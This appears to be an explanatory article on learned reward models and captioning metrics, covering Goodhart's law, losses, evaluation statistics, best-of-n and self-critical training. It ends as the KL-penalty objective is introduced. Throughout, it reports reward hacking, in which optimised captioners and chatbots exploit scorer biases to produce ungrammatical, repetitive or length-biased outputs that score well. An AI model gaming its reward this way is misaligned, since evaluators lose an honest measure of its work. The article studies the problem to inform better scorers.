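# Learned reward models as evaluators, and how optimised generators exploit them

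## Learned scores as judges and as training targets

A learned reward model takes in another model's output, such as an image caption or a chatbot's answer, and returns a number that estimates how good people would find it. Developers use these scores to compare systems and also to train them, adjusting a model until its outputs score higher. Training on a score makes it a less trustworthy measure. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho and colleagues (2022) trained an image captioner to raise its CLIPScore, a measure of how well a caption matches its picture. The average score rose from 0.758 to 0.860, but the captions became less grammatical, and one description of parked aeroplanes ended "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn".

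### Captions and the ways to score them

A generator is a model that produces outputs, such as a captioner, a chatbot or an image model. A scorer rates an output's quality with a number, and can be anything from a formula that counts shared words to a neural network with billions of parameters.

An image captioner takes a picture and writes a sentence or a paragraph about it. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) points out that a caption for accessibility has to replace the picture, while a caption in a news article usually adds to it, and that most research assumes replacement without saying so. The paper shows one photograph with three valid captions that share no content words: one about Lego figures in a desert, another about a pyramid with statues of kings, and a third about some people and a dog by an old monument. A good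 scorer would have to rate all three highly and still give a low score to a fluent sentence about some other picture. Mistakes here also affect larger vision-language models, because developers use machine-written captions to train them.

A reference-based metric measures how closely a machine's caption resembles captions that people have written for the same test image. BLEU, which came from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that the machine and human captions share. CIDEr also compares word sequences but gives more weight to those that are rare across the whole collection, so matching "a man" adds little to the score. SPICE compares graphs of the objects and relations that each caption mentions. With all three metrics, a true detail adds nothing to the score if the human captions omit it. Cho and colleagues give the example of a restaurant's blue sign, which one of their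 captioning models mentioned but none of the human captions did.

A reference-free metric compares the caption with the image directly. CLIPScore relies on CLIP, a model that learned from a huge collection of web images and their accompanying text to map pictures and sentences into the same space of vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, with negative values set to zero, times a constant:

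CLIPScore(image, caption) = 2.5 × max(cos(image vector, caption vector), 0)

An average of 0.758 therefore corresponds to a cosine of about 0.30. The formula doesn't measure grammar, and CLIP was not trained to produce well-formed sentences, so a jumble of relevant words can score well.

Some newer metrics, such as Polos, are models trained to predict the scores people give to captions. Few captioning papers use them. A survey by Berger and colleagues counted 71 automatic metrics across 314 papers and found that the vast majority of the papers used only five (BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE), all of them reference-based. In the survey's own tests, on captions meant to replace the image, those five correlated only weakly with human ratings. Human evaluation has also become less common. The scores that most captioning papers report are therefore a rough guide to quality even when no model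 has been trained on them.

### Proxy scores and Goodhart's law

True quality is what the developer wants, and it is usually too expensive to measure on every output. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of a response's helpfulness, which a person has to check carefully. The company therefore trains a reward model to predict what people would prefer, and optimises that prediction as a proxy score, an imperfect stand-in for true quality. The score can be wrong because the model mispredicts people's preferences or because, as OpenAI notes, those preferences themselves miss what matters.

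*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts this into symbols. Let r\*(x, y) be the true value of an output y for an input x (for a captioner, x is the image and y the caption), and let r̃(x, y) be the proxy score. The proxy is misspecified if it ranks outputs differently from r\*. The paper calls the difference r\* − r̃ the proxy gap, and defines reward hacking as optimisation that shifts the generator towards outputs with a high r̃ while r\* gets worse. Ranking is the more useful of the two ideas, because adding ten points to every proxy score would change the gap everywhere without changing which caption scores highest.

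The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. Lambert quotes this version in *Over Optimization*, a textbook chapter on training from human feedback. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities.

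That slogan covers two different outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the discrepancy between goal and measure. If someone ranks a thousand captions by M and keeps the top ten, each caption may have been kept for a high G, a high ξ or some of each. Under what the paper calls a weak Goodhart's law, raising M past some point no longer improves G, and under a strong one it lowers G. Which of these occurs depends on how the discrepancies are distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, say that the harmful outcome is often observed in training against reward models.

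Lambert distinguishes over-optimising a proxy from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and then does worse at the same task on new ones. A model that over-optimises a proxy earns higher proxy scores on new examples too, but the proxy never quite measured what was wanted. A fresh test set therefore doesn't reveal the problem if the same scorer marks it. Cho and colleagues, for example, measured their 0.860 on test images that the captioner had not trained on.

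### The same job in two uses

A metric and a reward model both take a generator's output and return a number. People use a metric's number to report how good the generator is, and a reward model's number to train the generator or choose among its outputs. Gehrmann's (2025) position paper, *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, builds on this similarity. Both kinds of scorer aim to agree with human raters, need good rating data, and pick up spurious cues such as length or a confident tone.

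Metrics and reward models also differ in design. A metric tends to measure one narrow aspect of quality, using a definition that other groups can reuse. A reward model usually has to cover many tasks and also reflect its owner's policies, such as which requests a chatbot should refuse. Gehrmann concludes that such reward models do not transfer well between organisations, and doubts that general-purpose benchmarks for them mean much.

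In captioning, the tasks are narrow enough that even this difference mostly disappears. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) evaluates both reference-based metrics and reward models as scorers of video captions. It tests whether each metric puts pairs of captions in the right order, using a set that people had rated from 1 to 5, with some deliberately bad captions mixed in. This kind of test is the same whether the scorer will later be used to report results or to train a model.

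### Metrics as rewards before the reward model

Researchers were training generators on metrics well before chatbots had reward models. A captioner is ordinarily trained to predict each word of a human caption from the correct words before it. In use, it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes, and evaluators then score the result with BLEU or CIDEr, which played no part in the training. In 2016, Ranzato and colleagues proposed closing this mismatch by training on the metric directly. Because a metric like BLEU jumps as words change, it has no smooth gradient to follow, so they used REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that samples a sentence, scores it, and makes higher-scoring sentences more likely.

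According to Gehrmann, by 2018 groups had applied this family of methods to machine translation, image captioning, video captioning and summarisation, using word-overlap metrics as the reward. The standard reward for captioners became similarity to human captions, usually measured with CIDEr. Almost at once, generators began producing disfluent text that scored well. Researchers responded by adding the old word-prediction objective back into training or by writing extra reward terms by hand. Gehrmann reports that metrics comparing meaning instead of wording helped considerably, because a generator could no longer gain much by producing the right words in no sensible order. The CLIPScore captioner suggests that this improvement had limits, since CLIPScore also compares meaning.

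For a while, a learned metric might be tested against human ratings before it was used as a training reward. BLEURT, a learned metric for generated text, appeared in 2020 and was then evaluated in the annual shared task that compares translation metrics by how closely they match human ratings. Only after that, in 2021, was it used as a training reward for translation.

The modern reward model came from work on games and robotics, for which Christiano and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. By 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had applied the method to summarisation, training a dedicated model on human preferences between summaries. Gehrmann notes that they checked their preference data against ROUGE, an old word-overlap metric, but did not use the newer semantic metrics or the human preference collections that already existed.

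### How far apart the two fields are

To find out whether this was a wider pattern, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per year from each field for 2021 to 2025, which gave roughly 10,000 citations per field per year. Citations from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the total, while nearly 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other work on rewards. Reward-model papers also cited more recent work. In papers from 2025, 62.2% of their citations went to work less than two years old, compared with 46.8% for papers on metrics.

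The exact percentages may be inaccurate, as Gehrmann also warns. The analysis assigned a cited paper to one field if its title or abstract contained "metric", and to the other if it contained "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy". This would miss a paper that proposes a metric but calls it an evaluation method, so citations of metric papers are probably more common than the figure shows. The broad separation between the fields is easier to believe, since it held in every year and with smaller samples of papers.

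Gehrmann then asks whether the separation costs anything, and tests an old metric on a new reward-model benchmark. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-RewardBench*, had built a multilingual test for reward models, part of which presents two translations of the same text and asks which one human translators rated higher. On the harder pairs, where the ratings lie close together, they saw a clear drop in accuracy for the models they tested. No translation metric was among those models. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, which is tiny beside the language models in the comparison. These are the percentages of hard pairs that each scorer got right, where guessing would give 50:

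| Scorer | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 62.5 | 66 | 72 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56 | 61 | 67.5 | 85 |

The most prominent result is CometKiwi's score of 86 on English to Chinese, against GPT-4o's 80. Each direction has only 100 hard pairs, so the gap is six pairs, and scores in this range have a standard error of three to four points. Gehrmann's own comparison covers only GPT-4o and Aya Expanse. In the last two rows, taken from the results of Gureja and colleagues, two other language models score within two points of CometKiwi. CometKiwi also does much worse than GPT-4o in both directions into English, and averages 68 over the four directions to GPT-4o's 72. The language models date from 2024, and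 much stronger ones have since replaced them. The results support a more modest claim, that a small metric anyone could have downloaded was competitive on part of the benchmark, which is still awkward for the benchmark's builders because they had not tried it.

A companion experiment does the reverse, testing language models on a benchmark for metrics. The task is to judge whether a summary is attributable to its source article. A dedicated model reached a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, and the best language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.50. However, the dedicated model had trained on ratings from the same collection and may have learned those raters' habits. Gehrmann acknowledges this possibility and leaves open whether language models have caught up.

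### Why Gehrmann wants the fields to stay separate

Gehrmann recommends that the two fields share methods but remain separate. Sharing methods would include testing new scorers on both kinds of benchmark and agreeing on how to handle ties and calibration. The main reason to keep the fields separate is Goodhart's law. A scorer may track human preferences well on ordinary outputs but go wrong on rare ones, and training can push a generator towards those rare outputs. If the same scorer is then used to evaluate the generator, its errors look like progress. Gehrmann also worries about monoculture, where everyone optimises for the same handful of benchmarks and developers fit their models to a leaderboard. Having several different targets makes that harder.

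The argument is about research fields, but it applies more strongly to individual scorers, and captioning research has never separated the scorers it uses as judges from those it uses as training targets. *Pretrained Image-Text Models are Secretly Video Captioners* (2025) trains a video captioner on CIDEr and reports CIDEr gains of about 6.5% with one underlying language model and 3.4% with another as evidence of closer alignment with human judgement. METEOR and ROUGE-L also rose, but they too measure resemblance to the human captions, so their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024), which compares several rewards for captioners, treats it as expected that training on a metric gives the best result on that metric. A ranking by CLIPScore will therefore tend to favour captioners trained on CLIPScore, regardless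 of how well their captions read.

Replacing the formulas with general-purpose models has not solved the problem. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that captioners trained on reward models or on the judgements of prompted language models exploit the scorer's bias towards long or short captions without describing the image any better.

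## How human judgements are turned into a scoring model

To build a learned scorer, a developer collects outputs, asks people to judge them, and adjusts a neural network until its scores match their judgements. For example, Wada, Kaneda and colleagues (2024) developed Polos, a metric for captions, and trained and tested it on Polaris, a dataset of 131,020 judgements they gathered from 550 people.

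### Collecting captions and judgements

A network learns only the distinctions that its examples contain, so the choice of captions matters. Wada and colleagues ran ten captioning models on photographs from two standard image collections, MS-COCO and nocaps. The models date from 2015 to 2023, and the team included old ones so that caption quality would vary. They decided against training on Flickr8k, an older rated collection, because its captions are human sentences that a retrieval system matched to photographs. Most of them therefore fit the picture badly, and none has the typical faults of machine writing.

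Crowd workers rated how appropriate each caption was for its image on a five-point scale, considering fluency, relevance and descriptiveness. Because a single number covers all three, a fluent caption that omits half of what the image shows can get the same 3 as a clumsy but complete one. The team discarded ratings from workers who answered implausibly fast or always gave the same value, and rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 1.

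Berger and colleagues found captioning studies that, instead of asking for ratings, had people choose the better of two captions, answer yes-or-no questions about one, or use a caption to pick out the right picture. Chatbot developers mostly show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Raters then don't have to decide what a score of 4 means, but their choice doesn't show whether both answers were bad.

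Wada and colleagues report about eight raters per caption in the Polaris dataset. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the ratings in the released training and test sets and found an average of three per image-caption pair. About 63% of the pairs have a single rating, which is almost always the lowest score. Most acceptable captions were therefore rated by several people, while the lowest scores usually come from only one.

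### From answers to a loss

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model's outputs fit the human labels, and training changes the model in small steps to reduce it. For pairwise choices, the usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It turns the difference between two scores, r(A) and r(B), into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

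loss = −ln P(the output that the rater chose)

Suppose a reward model gives caption A a score of 1.2 and caption B a score of 0.2. The difference of 1 implies a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. The size of the correction to the score difference equals the probability the model assigned to the caption the rater didn't choose, so it is 0.27 if the rater chose A and 0.73 if the rater chose B. Labels to which the model assigned a low probability therefore produce the largest corrections, even when those labels are wrong.

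Only the gap between two scores enters the loss, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. If 73 out of 100 raters choose A over B, the average loss is lowest when A's score is almost exactly 1 higher than B's. The gap therefore reflects how consistently people prefer one output, but it doesn't distinguish a small advantage that raters sometimes miss from a large one that a minority dislikes.

Regression on ratings gives each output its own target. Polos uses the squared difference between its score and the human rating as its loss. For one caption with an average human rating of 0.75, Polos gave 0.745, a squared error of 0.000025. CLIPScore gave the same caption 0.402, for a squared error of 0.121. A regression score can be read on the raters' scale, where 0.75 corresponds to 4 out of 5. Wada and colleagues chose regression partly because two captions of one picture may describe different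 things, in which case asking which is better makes little sense.

Pearl, a newer captioning metric, also predicts ratings but uses the Huber loss. This loss grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones, so outlying ratings affect the model less than they would under squared error. Hirano, Wada and colleagues trained Pearl on Spica, a collection of 333,397 judgements from 2,360 people (*LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings*, 2025).

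Direct comparisons of regression and Bradley-Terry losses come from chatbots, and they disagree. The choice of loss seems to matter less than what the raters were able to express. *HelpSteer2* is a set of chatbot answers for which people gave both ratings and pairwise preferences. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports 92.7 for the best regression model and 93.0 for the best Bradley-Terry model, which gave more weight to strong preferences. Training with regression first and Bradley-Terry afterwards reached 93.7. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used the same data with many different starting models and found that regression did much better. However, the preference data left out answers that raters could not tell apart, because a binary choice cannot record a tie, so the two methods learned from slightly different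 information. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) adds a third option, an ordinary classifier that labels each answer separately as preferred or not, which generally did better than Bradley-Terry.

### What the trained model computes

A reward model for chatbots is typically a chatbot with a different last layer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) starts from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and adds a layer that converts the model's internal vector at the end of an answer into a single number, the answer's score. It also trains generative reward models, which write a critique of the answer before scoring it.

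Polos is much smaller. It takes in the image, the caption to be scored and several human-written captions for the same image. Two existing models turn these into vectors. CLIP encodes the image and all the captions, and a version of the language model RoBERTa encodes the captions a second time. Polos then compares the new caption's vector with those of the image and each human caption by calculating the absolute difference and the product at each position. For example, the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) give differences of (0.2, 0.2) and products of (0.48, 0.48).

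The products add up to 0.96, the cosine that CLIPScore would use. A cosine counts every position equally, so Polos passes the differences, the products and the original vectors to a small network, which learns from the ratings how much each position should count. The network produces a score between 0 and 1 for each human caption, and Polos keeps the highest, so a new caption only has to match one of them well.

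Wada and colleagues removed parts of Polos to see how much each contributed. Without the differences and products, its correlation with human ratings fell by 6 to 18 points out of 100, depending on the collection. Without the image, it fell by only 0.4 to 1.4 points. They call the image's role pivotal, but these results suggest that Polos works mainly by comparing captions with other captions.

The small network may not add much either. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with ridge regression, a simple linear formula, applied to the same CLIP vectors. On three recent test sets, they could not distinguish the formula's accuracy from that of Polos. Switching to vectors from SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, improved the formula's accuracy by 1.2 to 1.9 points. Much of a learned captioning metric's accuracy therefore comes from the general-purpose models it is built on, and it probably inherits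 their blind spots.

### Scorers that did not learn from caption ratings

Early learned metrics were trained without human ratings because ratings cost too much to collect. In *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell human captions from machine captions. A caption's score was the network's estimate of the probability that a person wrote it. Sharif, White and colleagues (2020) did the same in *LCEval*, with a network that combined older metrics such as CIDEr and SPICE. They explain that training a regression model to predict ratings would have needed many rated captions, whereas authorship labels are free. The method assumes that human captions are better and that the difference is easy to detect, which becomes less true as captioning models improve.

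*CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) uses OpenAI's CLIP model without further training or any caption ratings. OpenAI had trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, raising the cosine between images and texts that belonged together and lowering it for mismatched ones. To score a caption, CLIPScore puts the words "A photo depicts" before it and has CLIP convert the caption and the image into vectors of 512 numbers. The formula multiplies the cosine between the two vectors by 2.5, because in practice the cosines ran from about zero to 0.4. CLIPScore agrees with raters to the extent that they care about whether a caption matches its picture.

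When human captions are available, a variant called RefCLIPScore also compares the new caption with them. It takes the harmonic mean of the CLIPScore and the cosine similarity between the new caption and the closest human caption. For example, a CLIPScore of 0.75 and a cosine similarity of 0.85 give a RefCLIPScore of about 0.80.

A vision-language judge is a general-purpose model prompted to give a verdict on an image and its caption. Its developers usually trained it on human feedback, but for other tasks, such as answering questions and following instructions. Zhang and colleagues asked three such models to rate captions from 0 to 9. Using only the printed digit would produce many ties, so they averaged all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If a judge puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8, the average is 7.4, and dividing by 9 gives a score of 0.82.

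Small decisions in this procedure can matter. One judge, InternVL3.5-8B, sometimes began by writing out its reasoning. Preventing this raised its correlation with human ratings on one collection by 2.4 to 3.0 points, more than the usual difference between judges.

Researchers can also train a judge on caption ratings. In *RIGEL*, Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues (2026) first trained a small output layer to reproduce a vision-language model's probabilities for the scores 1 to 5. They then held that layer fixed and adjusted the rest of the model to match human ratings. The resulting model, Rigel, is a reward model, although it started as a judge.

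Judges are slow. In timings by Hirano and colleagues, FLEUR, an older judge, took 3.7 hours to score the test sets of three captioning benchmarks, while Pearl took about 2.6 minutes. Hours of scoring are tolerable for a final evaluation but a problem in training, where a scorer may have to rate millions of captions.

### Checking a scorer against people

The standard check is Kendall's correlation, which measures how often a scorer and people put captions in the same order. Suppose people rate four captions 1, 3, 4 and 5, and a scorer gives them 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. Of the six possible pairs of captions, the scorer orders five the same way as the raters and reverses one, the middle two. The correlation is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67, which captioning papers report as 67. A perfect scorer gets 100 and a random one about 0.

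Human ratings contain many ties, and the versions of the measure handle them differently. *EXPERT* (2025), which introduces another judge-based metric, follows the usual convention of Kendall's τ-c for most collections and τ-b for one with yes-or-no ratings. With C pairs in the same order, D in the opposite order, n captions and m different human scores, the formula is:

τ-c = 2(C − D) / (n² (m − 1) / m)

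For the four captions above, this is 8 / 12, again 0.67.

Pairwise accuracy, a simpler measure, is how often a scorer gives the higher score to the caption that most people chose. The PASCAL-50S collection has 4,000 pairs of captions with 48 human votes on each. Guessing would get 50%. CLIPScore gets 80.7% and Polos 86.5%, but many of the pairs are easy. When both captions are correct and written by people, CLIPScore falls to 56.5% and Polos to 70.0%. The raters also compared the two captions with another human caption, without seeing the picture. This favours metrics that also compare captions with human ones.

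Both checks apply to individual captions. Researchers sometimes average a metric's scores for each captioner instead and check whether the averages rank the captioners correctly, which Sharif and colleagues call system-level correlation. Averaging hides many errors, and older metrics look much better on this test. The test is less useful for judging a reward model because training and best-of-n selection (drawing several outputs and keeping the highest-scoring one) both depend on the scores of single captions.

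### How close the scorers come to people

The table shows Kendall correlations, multiplied by 100, on three collections of human ratings. The CIDEr and CLIPScore figures come from Wada and colleagues, and the others from Zhang and colleagues. All the scorers except CLIPScore had access to human captions.

| Scorer | How it works | Polaris | Flickr8k-Expert | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | word overlap | 52.1 | 43.9 | 37.7 |
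| CLIPScore | image-text cosine | 52.3 | 51.2 | 53.8 |
| Polos | regression on ratings | 57.9 | 56.4 | 58.1 |
| Pearl | regression on ratings | 57.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | prompted judge | 60.5 | 55.4 | 64.7 |
| Rigel | judge trained on ratings | not comparable | 59.0 | 66.3 |

Rigel has no comparable figure for Polaris because its training data, Spica, contains 68% of the Polaris test ratings. Pearl scores 61.3 on Polaris when trained on all of Spica, but 57.6 when Zhang and colleagues remove the shared captions, which is enough to drop it from first place to twelfth in their ranking. *EXPERT* reports results on the Polaris and Nebula test sets to avoid overlap with its training data, but Nebula reuses Polaris judgements, and the audit found half of the Polaris test ratings in EXPERT's training files. The effect on EXPERT's scores is unknown, though DENEB, a metric trained on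 Nebula, gained less than a point from the duplicates.

How these figures compare with agreement among people depends on which captions are included. Wada and colleagues cite a correlation of about 73 between people on Flickr8k, well above anything in the table. Zhang and colleagues excluded captions with the lowest rating and compared each remaining rating with the average of the other ratings for the same caption. People then scored 31.1 on Polaris and 52.5 on Flickr8k-Expert. The InternVL judge scored significantly higher on Polaris, at 33.5, and about the same on Flickr8k-Expert, at 52.7. A judge can beat this human figure because an average of a few ratings is a noisy estimate of what people in general think. The best scorers therefore rank acceptable captions about as well as a small group of raters, but the raters don't agree with each other very well.

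The correlations over all captions mostly reflect the easier skill of spotting the lowest-rated ones. About a quarter of the Polaris test ratings are the lowest possible, mostly for captions that do not belong to the image. Telling these from the rest accounts for about 70% of the InternVL judge's correlation of 60.5. With the lowest-rated captions removed, even BLEU-1, which counts shared single words, does better than CLIPScore on all three recent test sets.

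Choosing between captions of the same image is closer to what a reward model does in training. On this task, the InternVL judge agreed with people on 73% of pairs in Polaris and 84% in Flickr8k-Expert. The Polaris figure comes from only 539 pairs, too few to show which of the leading scorers is best.

### Where error enters

Some human labels are wrong. Wada and colleagues examined 100 captions whose Polos score differed from the human rating by at least 0.25, a full step on the five-point scale, and attributed nine of the errors to the raters. Most of the other errors were overestimates that better labels alone would not have fixed. Polos gave too high a score to 29 captions that left out important details, 22 that got details wrong and 11 that were ungrammatical.

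Careful raters also disagree. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Koyama and colleagues report values of 0.44 for Spica, 0.37 for an older caption collection and 0.45 for their own video captions. Averaging the ratings hides this disagreement, since a caption that half the raters love and half hate gets the same target as one that everybody finds mediocre. The people a caption is meant for may also disagree. Hessel and colleagues cite a study in which blind and low-vision users differed over whether a caption should put correctness ahead of detail.

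A scorer can also reduce its loss by using features that only correlate with quality. In the PASCAL-50S pairs where a person wrote one caption and a machine the other, Hessel and colleagues found that length alone picked the preferred caption 63.6% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a model that gives every caption the same score has an average loss of 0.69 on such pairs. A model that uses only which caption is longer, with the score gap set to match those odds, has a loss of 0.66. Training therefore favours some reliance on length unless other features already explain the preference.

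Finally, a scorer has to rate outputs unlike any that people judged. Polaris captions average nine words and come from ten ordinary captioning models, none of them trained against Polos, so its ratings give little guidance on how to score a 200-word description or a string of repeated phrases. Cui and colleagues had a similar problem with their classifier of human and machine captions. People use more rare words than captioning models do, so a simple version of the classifier tended to label random sequences of words as human writing. The team added scrambled captions, captions with random words and captions from other images to the training data as negative examples. This made the metric more robust to those distortions, but the team had to think of them in advance.

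## How a generator is pushed towards a high score

How often a reward model has to score outputs unlike the ones people judged depends on how developers use its scores. Developers can use the scores to choose between finished models, to choose between one model's outputs, or to train the model. The pressure towards high scores increases roughly in that order, although picking the highest-scoring of tens of thousands of outputs can exert more pressure than a short training run.

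### Choosing among finished models

The mildest pressure comes from scoring several versions of a model on the same images and keeping the one with the highest average. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues did this at two points in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016). While first training most of their captioners to predict the words of human captions, they measured CIDEr after each pass through the training data and kept the best-scoring version. Later they trained each design from four random starting points and reported the best of the four.

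Picking the highest-scoring candidate adds little when the candidates have similar scores. For one design, the four CIDEr scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 points around a mean of 113.8. The highest of four random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about one standard deviation above the mean, so picking the best candidate added about 0.3 points, whether its captions were better or it scored higher by chance.

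### Best-of-n

Best-of-n applies the same idea to single outputs. The generator produces n captions for an image, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. This changes which captions reach the user without changing the generator. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) therefore treat the procedure as a new generator with its own probabilities and ask how far it has moved from the original.

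The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence:

KL = average of ln(p_new(y) / p_start(y)), over outputs y drawn from the new generator

Here p_start(y) is the probability that the original generator produces y, and p_new(y) is the probability after selection or training. The result is in nats. If every output the new generator produces is now about 2.7 times as likely as before, the divergence is 1 nat. For best-of-n, the standard formula is:

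KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive it, we rank all possible captions by score and let u be the fraction that a given caption beats. For a single random draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, the density at u is n × u^(n−1) times as high. The average of ln u over these winning draws is −1/n, so the average of ln(n × u^(n−1)) is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried. When n is large, each tenfold increase in samples adds only about 2.3 nats, so optimising strongly this way takes a great deal of computing.

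Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when the generator rarely draws the same output twice. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-2 returns the good one three times out of four, which gives a divergence of 0.13 nats, while the formula gives 0.19. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, however large n becomes, because selection can at most double the good output's probability. The formula also overstates the divergence for a captioner that keeps writing the same few sentences about a picture.

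Choosing the highest-scoring of several outputs can exploit a scorer's errors even without further training of the generator. Suppose one caption in a thousand contains a flaw that the scorer rates above every sound caption. A user who gets a single random caption sees the flaw 0.1% of the time. With best-of-16 that rises to 1.6%, and with best-of-1,000 to 63%, because selection returns a flawed caption whenever the batch contains one. The generator itself produces the flaw no more often than before. Selection can only return captions the generator already writes, so a flaw that appears once in a billion captions will almost never turn up among a thousand.

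### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Best-of-n needs a scorer that can rate a caption without help. Metrics such as CIDEr need human captions for comparison, and a new photograph has none. Minimum Bayes risk decoding gets round this by using the generator's other outputs as substitute references. The generator draws a set of candidates, the metric compares each candidate with all the others, and the developer keeps the one with the highest average:

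chosen output = the candidate h with the highest average of metric(h, y), over all sampled outputs y

For example, a generator might produce three captions of one picture: "a dog on a rug", "a dog lying on a rug" and "a dog with a ball". If the metric gives 0.8 for the first and second, 0.5 for the first and third, and 0.6 for the second and third, their average scores against the other two captions are 0.65, 0.70 and 0.55, respectively. The second caption wins because it has the highest average. If the generator draws a sentence several times, all the copies stay in the set, so likely sentences have more weight in the averages.

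*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) used this procedure for translation, with 1,000 samples per sentence. Comparing every sample with every other takes about a million metric calls per sentence. The generator's samples stand in for human translations, so the method assumes that they resemble what human translators would write.

The choice of metric affects which translations are selected. English-to-German translations selected with a recent version of the learned metric BLEURT had an average log-probability of −24.4 under the translation model, compared with −11.5 for ordinary beam search, which looks for a highly probable sentence. Professional translators rated the BLEURT selections better, even though they were much less probable under the model. The training data for that version of BLEURT included random sentence pairs, partly because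 lists of candidates often contain very bad translations that the metric has to detect.

Any rule that picks one of n samples makes an output at most n times as likely as before, so the divergence from the original distribution can't exceed ln n, or 6.9 nats for 1,000 samples.

### Reinforcement learning and self-critical training

Reinforcement learning removes that limit by changing the generator and then sampling from the changed version. REINFORCE, the algorithm that Ranzato and colleagues used, makes each sampled caption more likely in proportion to its score. Since CIDEr is never negative, even poor captions are made more likely, though less so than good ones. The updates point in the right direction on average but are very noisy. Subtracting a good baseline from the score reduces the noise, and the average direction stays the same as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled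 caption.

Self-critical sequence training, which Rennie and colleagues introduced, takes its baseline from the captioner's own normal behaviour. For each training image, the captioner writes two captions. For the greedy caption it picks the most probable word at every step, as it would in use. For the sampled caption it draws each word at random according to its probabilities. The scorer rates both, and the difference weights the update:

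weight = score(sampled caption) − score(greedy caption)

The update makes the words of the sampled caption more likely if the caption scores higher and less likely if it scores lower. According to *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020), this had become the standard way to train captioners by 2020.

For example, suppose the greedy caption scores 1.00 and the sampled one 1.20, so the weight is 0.20. At one position, the captioner gave "ball" a probability of 0.50, "frisbee" 0.30 and "toy" 0.20, and the sampled caption used "frisbee". The network computes a raw score for each word, then converts these scores into probabilities. The update raises the raw score of "frisbee" by 0.20 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.14, and lowers those of "ball" and "toy" by 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 and 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, all multiplied by a step size. With a step size of 1, the probability of "frisbee" rises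 from 30% to about 35%. Real steps are much smaller. Every word in the sampled caption gets the same weight of 0.20, including any that made the caption worse.

Thousands of such steps can greatly change a captioner's output. Rennie and colleagues list the captions that an ensemble of four captioners gave for a photograph of a bird. Before the training on CIDEr, "a white bird flying over a body of water" had an average log-probability of −0.455 per word, which gives the whole sentence a probability of between 1% and 2%. Afterwards the average was −0.025, which gives a probability of about 80%. Best-of-n could also have made this sentence more frequent, but the trained captioners usually write it without any search.

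Developers can replace CIDEr with any scorer that returns a number. In *Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran self-critical training with five reference-free metrics in turn, dividing the score difference by the greedy caption's score. All five metrics rose (CLIPScore, for example, went from 73.5 to 77.2), but the captions became repetitive.

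Luo changed only the baseline. The captioner samples five captions per image, and each caption's baseline is the average score of the other four. This reduced the noise further and needed no greedy caption. CIDEr rose from 126.6 to 129.6 with one captioner design, but with another the gain averaged only 0.6 over five runs.

### The KL penalty

Nothing in self-critical training keeps the captioner near its starting point. When Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a summariser on a reward model, they subtracted a penalty for drift. The objective is:

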